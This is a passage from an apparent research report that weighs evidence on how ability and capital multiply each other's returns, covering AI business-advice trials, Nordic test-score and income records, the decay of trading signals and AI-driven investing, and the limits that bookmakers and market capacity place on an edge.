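Past profit is also a poor measure of judgment because the stronger owners probably had more money. New chicks and solar panels cost money, even if the model had instructions to avoid expensive ideas. An owner with no savings may choose a discount because she can afford to offer one right away. The trial would have needed to hand out money as well as advice to separate judgment from capital.

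The study's other limits probably made the adviser look less useful than it could be. The follow-up lasted less than three months after access began, and 38% of the comparison group already used ChatGPT at least once a week. The adviser also used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A model that gave fewer bad suggestions might do less harm to weaker owners, because they would have fewer to filter out. David Holtz, one of the researchers, estimates in a Columbia Business School article that the adviser cost only a few dollars per person to provide, so even a small average gain would have covered the cost.

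Human advisers have done better. Market Business News' *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment* reports that, among 930 growing businesses in Uganda, owners who worked with volunteer marketing professionals had monthly profits 35.8% higher than owners with no support. The volunteers typically worked with each owner for about two and a half months. They tended to steer owners towards better products that customers would pay more for, roughly the opposite of discounting. A mentor who stays that long can help an owner choose between ideas and carry them out, so the owner needs less judgment. But the Ugandan and Kenyan results are not directly comparable, because only the Ugandan programme screened its firms for ambition.

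### Newer trials of AI in business

The largest reported gain comes from Kim, Kim and Koning's (2026) *Mapping AI into Production*, which studied 515 high-growth startups in an online training programme. All the firms received technical training and credits for frontier AI models. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* dates these sessions to September and October 2025.

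The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, and their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme without hiring any technical staff.

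In this trial, knowing what to do seems to have partly replaced money, which none of the earlier experiments showed. However, the gains were concentrated among the top tenth of firms, and a few large successes can raise an average substantially. Suppose nine firms each earn $1,000 and a tenth firm earns $11,000. If the tenth firm earned $29,000 instead, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high, but the other nine would be no better off. The firms also had free AI credits, so the trial doesn't show what the same knowledge would be worth to a founder who couldn't pay for the models. It also measured revenue over a few weeks rather than profit.

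The startups don't show the Kenyan split between stronger and weaker businesses. *The Mapping Problem*, a partly AI-drafted blog post that is critical of the study in other respects, reports that the gains did not depend on how well a firm was doing at the start. Founders who get into such a programme are probably more alike than a cross-section of Kenyan shopkeepers, so there may have been too few weak firms to show a difference.

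On well-defined tasks, AI has also helped people with less skill or experience more than others. J-PAL's *AI for social good* finds this pattern in early evidence from inside firms, including a trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Using advice on how to run a shop takes more judgment than using a suggested reply to a customer.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) shows what AI can add when a firm already has capital and customers. A large online retail platform tested seven uses of AI in randomised trials of 30,000 to 13 million subjects each, with prices and other inputs unchanged. The best of these tools raised sales by up to 16.3%, and small sellers gained the most, according to Columbia Business School.

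Studies without random assignment tend to produce larger estimates that are harder to trust. Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* reports on a November 2026 working paper about a Chinese platform, where small sellers that adopted AI tools had monthly sales 51.6% higher than similar sellers that did not. The researchers matched the two groups and compared their sales over time. This removes stable differences between the groups but can't rule out that sellers adopted AI just as they were putting more effort into growing.

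Several trials under way should add to this evidence. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes a trial in Tanzania with four groups, which get digital training, a voice-based AI adviser, both or neither. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial that will test a customised language model with entrepreneurs in Kampala.

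The charity GiveDirectly may come closest to testing money and advice together. It gave 832 people in rural Rwanda access to a chatbot based on ChatGPT, alongside its usual grants of about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes how people used the chatbot but has no comparison group. The charity next plans to compare cash alone with cash plus a chatbot, which would show whether adding advice improves on money alone. To show that money and advice each increase the other's effect, it would also need a group with only the chatbot and a group with neither, and the gain from both would have to exceed the sum of the separate gains.

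### From very small firms to large firms and AI systems

Returns in Sri Lanka and India were high because the owners couldn't borrow enough. If a top-ranked owner in Amravati could have borrowed at 2% a month, she would have kept investing until another $100 earned only about $2 a month. Her less able neighbour would have stopped at the same return, but with a smaller business. A grant would then have raised both owners' profits by about the same amount, even though ability mattered as much as before.

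Large firms are usually closer to this second situation. A well-run company that can borrow freely has already made its best investments, so another million dollars may earn little more than the interest rate. Its managers' ability shows up mainly in how large the company has become. The threefold gap in Amravati is good evidence that ability and capital multiply each other's effects where credit is scarce, but it can't be used to estimate what capital adds to such a company.

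The experiments also measure gains for a few firms at a time. A stall that wins customers with better advice may take them from the stall next door, and a trial that compares firms in different towns would miss that loss. If every stall had the same adviser, some of the gains would cancel out, as they did when many traders shared the same signal.

In all the AI trials, people or established firms held the money, and the AI worked inside their businesses. The results therefore show what AI adds to someone else's ability, capital and customers, not whether an AI system could obtain capital and customers for itself. Trials of AI-run shops test that more directly. When seeking capital, a new AI agent may have more in common with a stallholder in Amravati than with a large company, because it has no credit history or collateral and a lender would find it hard to judge its ability. Unlike the stallholder,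 who has to wait for a lottery to get money, the agent has an owner who can lend to it as soon as it looks profitable.

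## Population records of test scores, family wealth and success

Researchers can't assign cognitive ability by lottery, so they study large differences in it through records of people who already differ. The best records come from the Nordic countries, whose armed forces tested nearly every young man at about 18. Researchers can link those scores to the men's tax returns from decades later. But people with high scores also differ from others in schooling, family and much else.

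### What a correlation is worth in money

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Long-run studies usually find a correlation between intelligence scores and income of 0.2 to 0.4.

Suppose the correlation between IQ and the logarithm of income is 0.3, a typical person earns $50,000 a year, and the logarithm of income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. Someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the average of 100, then typically earns e^(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.2 times as much, or about $60,000. Over a 40-year career, the difference adds up to about $400,000. Yet about two-thirds of people with an IQ of 115 earn between $34,000 and $106,000, and a randomly chosen one has only a 59% chance of out-earning someone with an IQ of 100.

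Income, wealth and power also do not always go together. A surgeon may have a high income but large debts, an heiress may be wealthy without earning anything from work, and a government minister may decide how to spend billions while earning an ordinary professional salary. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between Swedish accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive ability, although judges and members of parliament have far more control over other people's lives than accountants do.

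### Does ability level off among the highest earners?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examines how able the highest earners are, whereas most studies examine how much able people earn. It uses the test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men and their average wages over 11 years around age 40.

Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Ability also levelled off in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

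Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau because they thought family connections and early luck determine who gets the best jobs. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains Denrell and Liu's model, which is behind this idea. People in the model try repeatedly to succeed, and each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled gain little from this because they would usually have succeeded anyway. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and the luckiest of them come to outnumber the most skilled at the top.

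Extra ability could still be valuable even if the plateau is real. Suppose 100 very able people each have a 10% chance of reaching the top, and 3,000 fairly able people each have a 1% chance. On average, 10 very able people and 30 fairly able people get there. Three-quarters of those at the top are only fairly able, but being very able still makes success ten times as likely.

According to Fortune (2023), Keuschnigg and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages were more deserving than those earning half as much, but the test measured only one kind of merit. The view that luck "probably plays a major role", quoted by University of Amsterdam (2023), is an interpretation that fits the plateau.

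There are reasons to doubt the plateau. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) points out that the top 1% of the sample contains only about 590 men, and that people near the top may receive much of their income as business profits instead of wages. Taxes could increase that share. VoxEU's *The ability gradient in tax responsiveness* reports that Swedes in the top tenth for ability respond twice as strongly as the average person to a large step in the income tax schedule, partly because able business owners shift their income. Wages may therefore understate what the most able owners earn.

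Three weeks after the Swedish study appeared, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the sample | 59,387 | 336,000 in the most restricted version |
| When they took the test | before military service | in the first weeks of service |
| Earnings | wages | wages and business income |
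| Average ability among the top tenth of earners | flat, then slightly lower in the top 1% | rises more and more steeply |

Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries look very similar. In Finland, however, average test scores keep rising with earnings, from about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings to the 68th for men at the 90th and the 80th for the top 1%. The Finnish data use a single typical value for the highest wages, which would tend to hide a rise near the top. Business income doesn't explain why Finland has no plateau either, since leaving it out made little difference.

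Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later found almost the same pattern in Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their finding that the top 1% of earners score one standard deviation higher than median earners, who score only half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%.

Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. One of his suggestions is that future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, which would make their scores less accurate. Luck and family connections are a less convincing explanation for Sweden's plateau, because they presumably matter in Finland and Norway too, where there is no plateau.

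In the Finnish figures, only 29% of the top 1% of earners scored in the highest of the test's nine grades. Very low scores are rare among top earners, but most are not exceptionally able by this measure.

### Mathematically gifted children

The top grade on a standard nine-grade scale covers about 4% of people, so it can't distinguish the very able from the exceptional. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, used a harder test. Children took the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance exam, before they turned 13. Many of them would have scored close to full marks on a test meant for their own age.

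The psychologists David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed these children for decades. Even within the top 1%, those who had scored highest were more likely to earn doctorates, publish scientific papers, obtain patents and have high incomes. Ability therefore still matters well above the highest level the Swedish scale measures.

Terviö describes a similar pattern among Finnish inventors, citing work by Aghion and colleagues. About 7% of men with the top score on the visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men with below-median scores.

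Much of the American evidence concerns achievement rather than influence. For example, employers often own the patents on their employees' inventions and may keep most of the profit. Families also chose to enter their children in the talent searches, and some of the children took accelerated courses, so the later gaps may partly reflect parents and teaching.

A high score in early childhood is a less reliable sign of adult ability than a later one, as PsyPost's *Early giftedness rarely lasts into adulthood, large developmental study finds* reports. Researchers who select children for very high scores also select some who were lucky on the day, and those children tend to score lower next time. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* notes that average scores are more stable from early adolescence, so testing at 12 avoids some of this problem.

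### Do able people accumulate more capital?

In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) compared income from work with income from interest, dividends and capital gains. They used the test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975 and their incomes in 2005–2007.

A one-standard-deviation higher score was associated with about 22% more income from work and about 80% more capital income. The larger percentage can still amount to less money. For a man with 300,000 kronor from work and 5,000 from capital, the increases would be 66,000 and 4,000 kronor. The capital figure excludes men with no capital income, and low scorers were especially likely to have none.

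Capital income is savings multiplied by the rate of return, so able people could have more of it because they save more or because they invest better. When Bastani and colleagues accounted for earlier savings, the link between ability and capital income changed only slightly. Inheritances did not explain the link either, in the smaller group for whom they had records. They also found that able men earned higher returns on their wealth.

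The link between ability and capital income was weaker when siblings were compared, which suggests that part of it comes from family background. Ability was still more than twice as strongly associated with capital income as with income from work. These results support the idea that able people accumulate capital, but brothers with different test scores can also differ in health, character and opportunities.

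Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa matched Finnish conscripts' test scores with their share dealings. Men with high scores were more likely to own shares, even among the richest tenth of the population. High scorers who traded also chose shares better, timed their trades better and got better prices. They were less likely to sell winning shares too early and keep losing ones too long. So ability can give an individual investor an edge, but it is hard to tell whether a large fund would have the same edge, because large orders move prices.

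Jay Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007) found a weaker link between IQ and wealth than between IQ and income, using a US survey that had followed about 7,400 people since their youth. Each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year after he adjusted for other differences between people. IQ's correlation with wealth was about 0.16, roughly half its correlation with income, and he could no longer detect a link with wealth after adjusting for other differences.

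The Swedish and American results don't directly contradict each other, because capital income and wealth are different measures. A family home may make up most of someone's wealth but give them no income until they sell it. The survey's test also measured school knowledge such as trigonometry. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes the test as an imperfect measure of general intelligence, with scores that anxiety and inattention can affect.

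*The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) found that most of the earnings gain from early ability comes through education. A comparison that holds education constant would therefore hide most of that gain.

### Who becomes a chief executive

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) examined the test records of more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, about level with doctors. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, personality and height, he was in the top 5%.

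Out of a million men, 170,000 are in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and only a tiny fraction of them can run a large company. Ability helps a man get considered, but experience, ambition, contacts and luck have to set him apart from the many others who are equally able. *Elite mobility among college graduated men in Sweden* similarly finds that cognitive ability has only a limited effect on which graduates become top earners in their organisations, while field of study, university and personality matter. But graduates have already been selected for ability, so comparing them with each other understates how much ability matters in the whole population.

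Children from rich families earn more partly because they work at firms that pay more for similar workers. Forsberg, Nybom and Stuhler (2024), in *Labor-market Drivers of Intergenerational Earnings Persistence*, calculated that pay differences between firms account for 31% of the link between parents' and children's earnings in Sweden. If parents who earn 10% more have children who earn 2% more, about 0.6 percentage points of that 2% would come from working at better-paying firms.

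The gap between people from richer and poorer families is present at the start of their careers and then widens. *Wages and their impact on individuals, households and firms* (2025) attributes most of the widening, but not the initial gap, to differences in skill. Young people from richer families therefore seem to have better access to good employers than their skills explain, while skill matters more later.

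### Money for starting a business and chances to invent

Evans and Jovanovic had concluded that too little capital stops many people from starting businesses. Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi (2004) challenged this in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*, using a long-running survey of American families. They found almost no relationship between wealth and starting a business except among the richest 5% of households, where richer people were more likely to start one.

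People who had received an inheritance were more likely to start a business, but so were people who would receive one only in later years. The later inheritances could not have paid for those businesses, so inheriting probably also reflects something else about the family, such as its contacts or attitude to risk.

Many American businesses need little money to start, which may explain why moderate differences in wealth have so little effect on who starts one. This result does not measure how much more a business earns with extra capital, so it is compatible with the large gains from randomised grants in poorer countries.

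In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. In New York City, third-grade test scores, from about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children. Even among children with top mathematics scores, those from rich families were much more likely to become inventors, and those from poor families rarely did.

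This pattern suggests that ability and family background multiply each other's effects, but the missing resource may have been contact with inventors rather than money. Children who moved to areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the technologies common there. An able child who knows inventors may learn that the career exists and how to enter it.

### Individuals and nations

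The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that cognitive ability matters far more for nations than for individuals. Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher wages, while one extra point in the national average goes with about 6% higher output per person. A ten-point difference would therefore correspond to about 10% higher pay for an individual but 80% higher output per person for a nation.

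Jones thinks people benefit from living among able people. He argues that groups with higher test scores tend to save more and cooperate better, and may vote for better economic policies. Skilled workers also make each other more productive when one mistake can ruin a whole product. If he is right, comparing people within one country misses much of the effect of ability, because everyone there shares these benefits.

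The best-known national IQ figures, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen compiled, are a weak basis for precise comparisons between countries. Some came from small or unrepresentative groups, and Lynn and Vanhanen estimated others from the figures for neighbouring countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) found substantially higher averages for sub-Saharan Africa when they included studies that Lynn had left out. Rebecca Sear (2022) argued that the figures are too unreliable for comparing countries at all. International school tests use better samples and also tend to show higher scores in richer countries, but they partly measure schooling.

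National wealth may also raise test scores, since rich countries can usually give children better food, healthcare and schools. Good government may raise both scores and income. North and South Korea began with very similar populations and now have vastly different incomes, so institutions can create a large income gap without any initial difference in ability.

Measurement error in individual test scores could make the individual effect look too small, while averaging scores over a country removes much of that error. But if 80% of the variation in test scores is real, correcting for error would raise the effect only from 1% to about 1.25% per point. The rest of the difference must come from the benefits that Jones describes, from reverse causation or from other differences between countries, and the national comparison can't separate these. A later section covers Patel's use of Jones's argument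 in discussing AI.

### Limits of the records and minds outside the human range

Military records omit some groups more than others. In Finland, tests cover about 85% of men above the 30th percentile of earnings but only 69% of those in the lowest tenth, probably because men with health problems were more likely to be exempt. Women are also largely absent. Bastani and colleagues found similar patterns for men and women when they used school grades, but grades measure effort as well as ability.

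Errors in test scores and income usually make the relationship between them look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.35 and a fifth of the variation in each measure is random error, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.28. Averaging income over 11 years, as the Swedish and Finnish studies did, removes some of the error in income.

The reward for cognitive ability also depends on the economy. In *Evolving Returns to Personality*, Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) found that it fell among Finnish men between 2001 and 2015, while Bastani and colleagues found a stable link between ability and income from work in Sweden over 25 years.

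Applying these figures to minds far outside the human range is much riskier. IQ ranks people within a population, so someone who scores 150 does not have 50% more intelligence than someone who scores 100. No test defines an IQ of 1,000, and nobody has observed whether the Swedish relationship between IQ and income from work continues that far. If it did, a mind with that score would earn about 160,000 times as much as an average person.

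The true gain could be much smaller, because a lack of physical inputs, customers or permission could still limit what such a mind earned. Able people may also earn high wages partly because they are scarce, and a system that could supply unlimited expert work would end that scarcity.

The gain could also be much larger. The people in these records all think at roughly human speed, have the same 24 hours in a day and can't copy themselves. Even within the human range, earnings rise more steeply near the top of the Finnish ability scale. A much more capable mind might also do things that no human can, and the records contain no examples of that.

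A study of how the cleverest chimpanzees got more food would not have predicted farming or cities, because humans can do things that no chimpanzee in the study could. But humans took hundreds of thousands of years to develop farming, and they relied on knowledge, tools and cooperation that no individual could have produced alone.

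## Market records of how long an edge lasts and how much it earns

A test score at 18 helps predict a man's income at 40, but a trading signal may lose most of its value within a few years of its discovery. Records from share, betting and prediction markets show how fast an edge fades and how much it can earn in the meantime.

### What happens to a signal after publication

Finance researchers have found many facts about companies that help predict their share returns, such as recent price changes or the ratio of sales to price. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) took 97 such signals from 80 studies and tracked them beyond the period covered by the original data. For each signal, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares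 and selling them, which makes money if the price falls.

| Period | Average length | Estimated monthly return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After the data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.43% | 26% lower |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.25% | 58% lower |

The middle period, after the original data end but before publication, helps separate the effect of false discoveries from that of competition. If researchers test 1,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by luck, and those will stop working as soon as the original data end. Competition should reduce returns mostly after publication, when traders can read the study. Some traders will have seen early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline in the middle period as the most that false discovery can explain. They attribute at least the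 remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publication. If the returns were only compensation for risk, publication should not have reduced them, because investors would still have disliked the risk.

Other evidence in the study fits the explanation that competition reduced the returns. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares the signals marked as bad. Returns held up better where shares were volatile or hard to trade, which made mispricing costly to correct. Markets may also have become more efficient in general, but when McLean and Pontiff removed effects common to all the signals in each month, returns still fell by 53% after publication.

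Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, make this explanation less certain. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer and selected those that had predicted returns in the past. Like the published signals, these ratios kept about half of their predictive power afterwards and lost the rest at about the same rate. Most had no journal article to alert traders to them. Perhaps traders find such patterns without help from academics, or perhaps luck explains more of the decline than McLean and Pontiff thought.

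Someone who finds a typical signal should expect about half of the return in the historical data, before trading costs. With $10 million in long positions and $10 million in short positions, they would earn about $25,000 a month instead of $58,000. An able investor who wants a steady income has to keep finding new signals.

### Language models that read the news

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The October 2025 version of the paper covers about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the price movements that followed these headlines.

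GPT-4 could follow reasoning that simpler tools missed. When the insurer Cigna dropped its attempt to merge with its rival Humana and announced a large share buyback, a commercial scoring tool rated the headline as good for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover at a high price.

A portfolio that followed GPT-4's ratings of overnight news would have been on the right side of the first price movement on 93% of days, with an average gain of 3.06%. But nobody could earn that gain, because prices had already moved when the market opened. About nine-tenths of the movement was over by then, and someone who traded at the opening and closed the positions that evening would have earned 0.34% a day and made money on 58% of days.

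Better models earned more in the simulation. The annual Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns vary, was 2.97 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5. It was negative for much simpler models such as GPT-2. GPT-4's ratio fell steadily over the period. The last column of the table assumes that monthly returns follow a bell curve.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Implied chance of losing money in a month |
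|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 3% |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 14% |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 25% |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 36% |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors began using language models and so removed the opportunity. They call the evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. The largest fall in the Sharpe ratio, from 6.54 to 3.68, came mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, though asset managers had started adopting similar tools that year. The periods are also so short that luck could explain much of the decline. A Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a margin of error of about ±4, and one estimated from five months has a margin of about ±3.

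OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so hardly anyone could have used it to earn the high returns of 2021 and 2022. By the time most investors could use the model, the edge was much smaller.

Costs would have taken much of what remained. The strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day, on both the buying and the selling side. A cost of 0.1% for each purchase and sale still leaves a total gain of over 100% for the whole period, compared with about 700% without costs. At 0.2%, the two sides together cost about 0.4% a day, more than the strategy earns. The post-opening price movements that GPT-4 predicted were also more than five times as large in small companies, whose shares are hardest to buy in quantity without moving the price.

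### An AI analyst with thirty years of hindsight

deHaan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, simulated an able investor who used only public information and could adjust the portfolios of real US mutual funds. Their "AI analyst" was a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. According to LeCompte, in *"Hire" an AI Analyst?*, they retrained it each year on all the data available up to then, with 170 variables from sources such as share prices and company accounts. It then changed each fund's holdings once a quarter.

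From 1990 to 2020, the adjusted portfolios beat 93% of the human managers over the lifetimes of their funds (Fortune, 2025). They earned an average of $17.1 million a quarter more than the human managers, compared with average fees of $3.6 million and an average market-beating return of $2.8 million. The result was so large that the researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and found none, deHaan told Walsh (2025).

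Some hindsight remains in a backtest even after researchers check the code for mistakes. The program learned only from past data, but the researchers chose it in the 2020s, when they knew that such methods worked well on this kind of problem. Leo Breiman published the random forest in 2001, so no fund manager had it in 1990. A manager at the time would also have had to guess which variables were worth collecting, and pay people to collect them. deHaan and colleagues partly accept this, since they interpret the $17.1 million as a measure of the cost of finding and processing "public" information. On that interpretation, managers passed up the money because the information was expensive to use, much as Grossman and Stiglitz would expect.

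The gain could not have lasted if every fund had copied the program. All investors together own the whole market, so they can't all earn more than it does. If thousands of funds had run the program, they would have tried to buy the same shares in the same week and pushed the prices up. A backtest can subtract an estimate of trading costs, but it uses prices from a time when nobody had the program.

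A single fund with the program in 1990 might well have kept much of the gain for years. Some later evidence from real funds supports this. *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?* (Zhang, 2024) used hiring to identify funds that had adopted AI and found that they outperformed the others, mainly by picking better shares among companies with a lot of available information. But well-run funds may be quicker to hire AI staff, so AI may not explain all of the difference. Funds using AI also had little competition from one another, at least among hedge funds, where AI-driven funds held only about 1.2% to 1.4% of assets in 2022–2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*.

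### An edge that lasted but could not grow

The best-known example of a lasting edge is the Medallion fund, which Renaissance Technologies has run since 1988. The firm, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, hired mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to find patterns in prices and kept their methods secret.

Renaissance doesn't publish Medallion's results. Most accounts rely on Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, which reports average annual returns from 1988 to 2018 of 66% before fees and 39% after. Official documents confirm enormous profits but not the exact returns. In 2014, a US Senate subcommittee investigating how hedge funds avoided tax put Renaissance's trading profits from one type of option contract at about $34 billion.

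Medallion's edge on each trade seems to have been tiny. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, as saying the firm was right about 50.75% of the time. If wins and losses are the same size, that is an edge of 1.5%. A trader with this edge has about a 56% chance of being ahead after 100 independent trades and a 93% chance after 10,000. Medallion made a very large number of trades and borrowed heavily, so it needed capital, fast computers and lenders as well as clever staff.

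At 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $270 billion in ten years. Renaissance instead reportedly held the fund at around $10 billion, paid out the profits and returned outside investors' money by 2005, leaving the fund mainly to current and former employees. The likely reason is limited capacity, which is the amount a strategy can invest before its own orders remove the profit. Many short-lived patterns are profitable only for small orders.

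Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, which hold shares for longer and can take much more money. In 2020, Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the largest of these funds lost about a fifth. The same firm ran both, so a difference in general ability probably does not explain the gap. The firm's best strategies were too limited in size to use for its clients' money, and its other strategies were not nearly as good.

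### Why investors may gain nothing from a skilled manager

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that a good manager's excess returns disappear as investors give her more money. Suppose a manager can beat a share index by 10 percentage points on her first dollar, but every $100 million in her strategy lowers the return on all of it by one percentage point. At $1 billion, she would only match the index.

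| Money in the strategy | Return above the index | Total gain above the index |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9% | $9 million |
| $300 million | 7% | $21 million |
| $500 million | 5% | $25 million |
| $700 million | 3% | $21 million |
| $900 million | 1% | $9 million |

The manager does best with $500 million in the strategy. If she charges a 1% fee, investors still earn more with her than in the index, so they send more money, which she puts in the index. Money keeps arriving until the fund reaches $2.5 billion, when her fees come to $25 million, exactly what the strategy earns above the index. Her investors then earn the same as they would from the index, and she keeps the whole value of her ability.

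If she could beat the index by 20% on her first dollar, she would put $1 billion into the strategy and gain $100 million. Doubling her ability quadruples her income, as it did for the entrepreneur who could borrow freely. Her investors would still earn only the index return, so their results are a poor guide to her ability. The argument also explains why the owners of a fund like Medallion would stop taking outside money once their own savings could supply all the strategy can use.

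The argument depends on investors being able to identify a good manager and respond quickly. That is hard in practice, and some good funds stay too small. DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to choose among mutual funds and found groups of them that beat the market after all costs, so investors in those funds kept some of the managers' gains. But finding the funds took a fairly sophisticated method, so this money too went to people with an unusual ability or tool.

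### Bookmakers who turned winners away

A bettor can also lose access to a market while the edge still exists. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, found a way to make money from football betting without knowing much about football. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and looked for any bookmaker offering a much better price than the rest.

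Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.00, so a winning $1 bet returns $2. These odds imply a 50% chance, but past results show that the true chance is about 3.4 percentage points lower, or roughly 46.6%, because bookmakers build in a profit. To be safe, Kaunitz and colleagues subtracted five points from the implied 50% and bet only if a bookmaker offered more than 1/0.45, or about 2.22. At odds of 2.25, the expected profit is about 5% of the stake. Bookmakers sometimes offer such odds to attract customers or balance the bets they have already taken.

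The researchers tested the method in four ways, each closer to real betting than the one before.

| Test | Bets | Profit with $50 bets | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Odds one to five hours before the match | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Paper trading | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real money | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% |

The real-money return would have been 7.2% if every stake had been the full $50, so the reported 8.5% may reflect smaller stakes on some bets. The two large tests on past odds are strong evidence that the method worked. The live tests are much weaker evidence, because someone picking bets at random would have had about a 1 in 11 chance of doing as well as the paper and real-money bets combined.

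About 30% of the odds on the researchers' screen had already changed by the time they checked the bookmaker's site, and they missed many other opportunities because nobody was there to place bets around the clock. A few months after the researchers began betting real money, bookmakers started to refuse or reduce their bets, and the researchers gave up. One site would take no more than $1.25, a bet that earns about 11 cents on average with an edge of 8.5%.

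Kaunitz and colleagues call the market rigged and compare the bookmakers' behaviour to bait advertising, in which a shop advertises a bargain it doesn't intend to sell. A bookmaker has reason to restrict successful bettors because it pays winners out of its own money, whereas an exchange matches customers with each other and collects a fee whoever wins. Restrictions also help to keep the odds wrong. On an open market, the bettors' orders would have moved the odds until the opportunity disappeared, but a bookmaker could leave generous odds in place and refuse bets from the people most likely to profit.

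The researchers' skill was in noticing a pattern, not in predicting matches better than bookmakers did. A forecaster who did predict better would probably face the same restrictions if her bets won consistently, and bookmakers might notice her even sooner. She would then have to move to an exchange, where prices are usually harder to beat.

### Who makes money on prediction markets

Polymarket, which matches traders with each other, records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can see how much each account made. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil looked for arbitrage opportunities. If exactly one of three candidates must win an election and their contracts cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and is certain to receive $1. Prices can also be inconsistent across related markets, but these opportunities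 are harder to find because someone has to work out how the questions are connected.

The researchers estimate that traders made about $40 million in profit from such inconsistencies. This required speed, software and some logic, but no opinion about who would win. Capital helps too, since the trader in the example must tie up 95 cents until the election to earn 5. If that takes a year, her 5.3% return may barely beat a savings account. The total also limits what greater ability could have earned from this source, because additional programs, however clever, would have been competing for roughly the same pool of mispricings.

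Profits on Polymarket seem very unequal. The blockchain analyst DeFi Oasis found that about 70% of 1.7 million trading addresses had lost money, while fewer than 0.04% (under 700 addresses) had made over 70% of all the profits. News outlets reported this count in December 2025, and it is less reliable than a peer-reviewed study. An address also doesn't always represent one person, since a trader can use several and a firm can trade through one.

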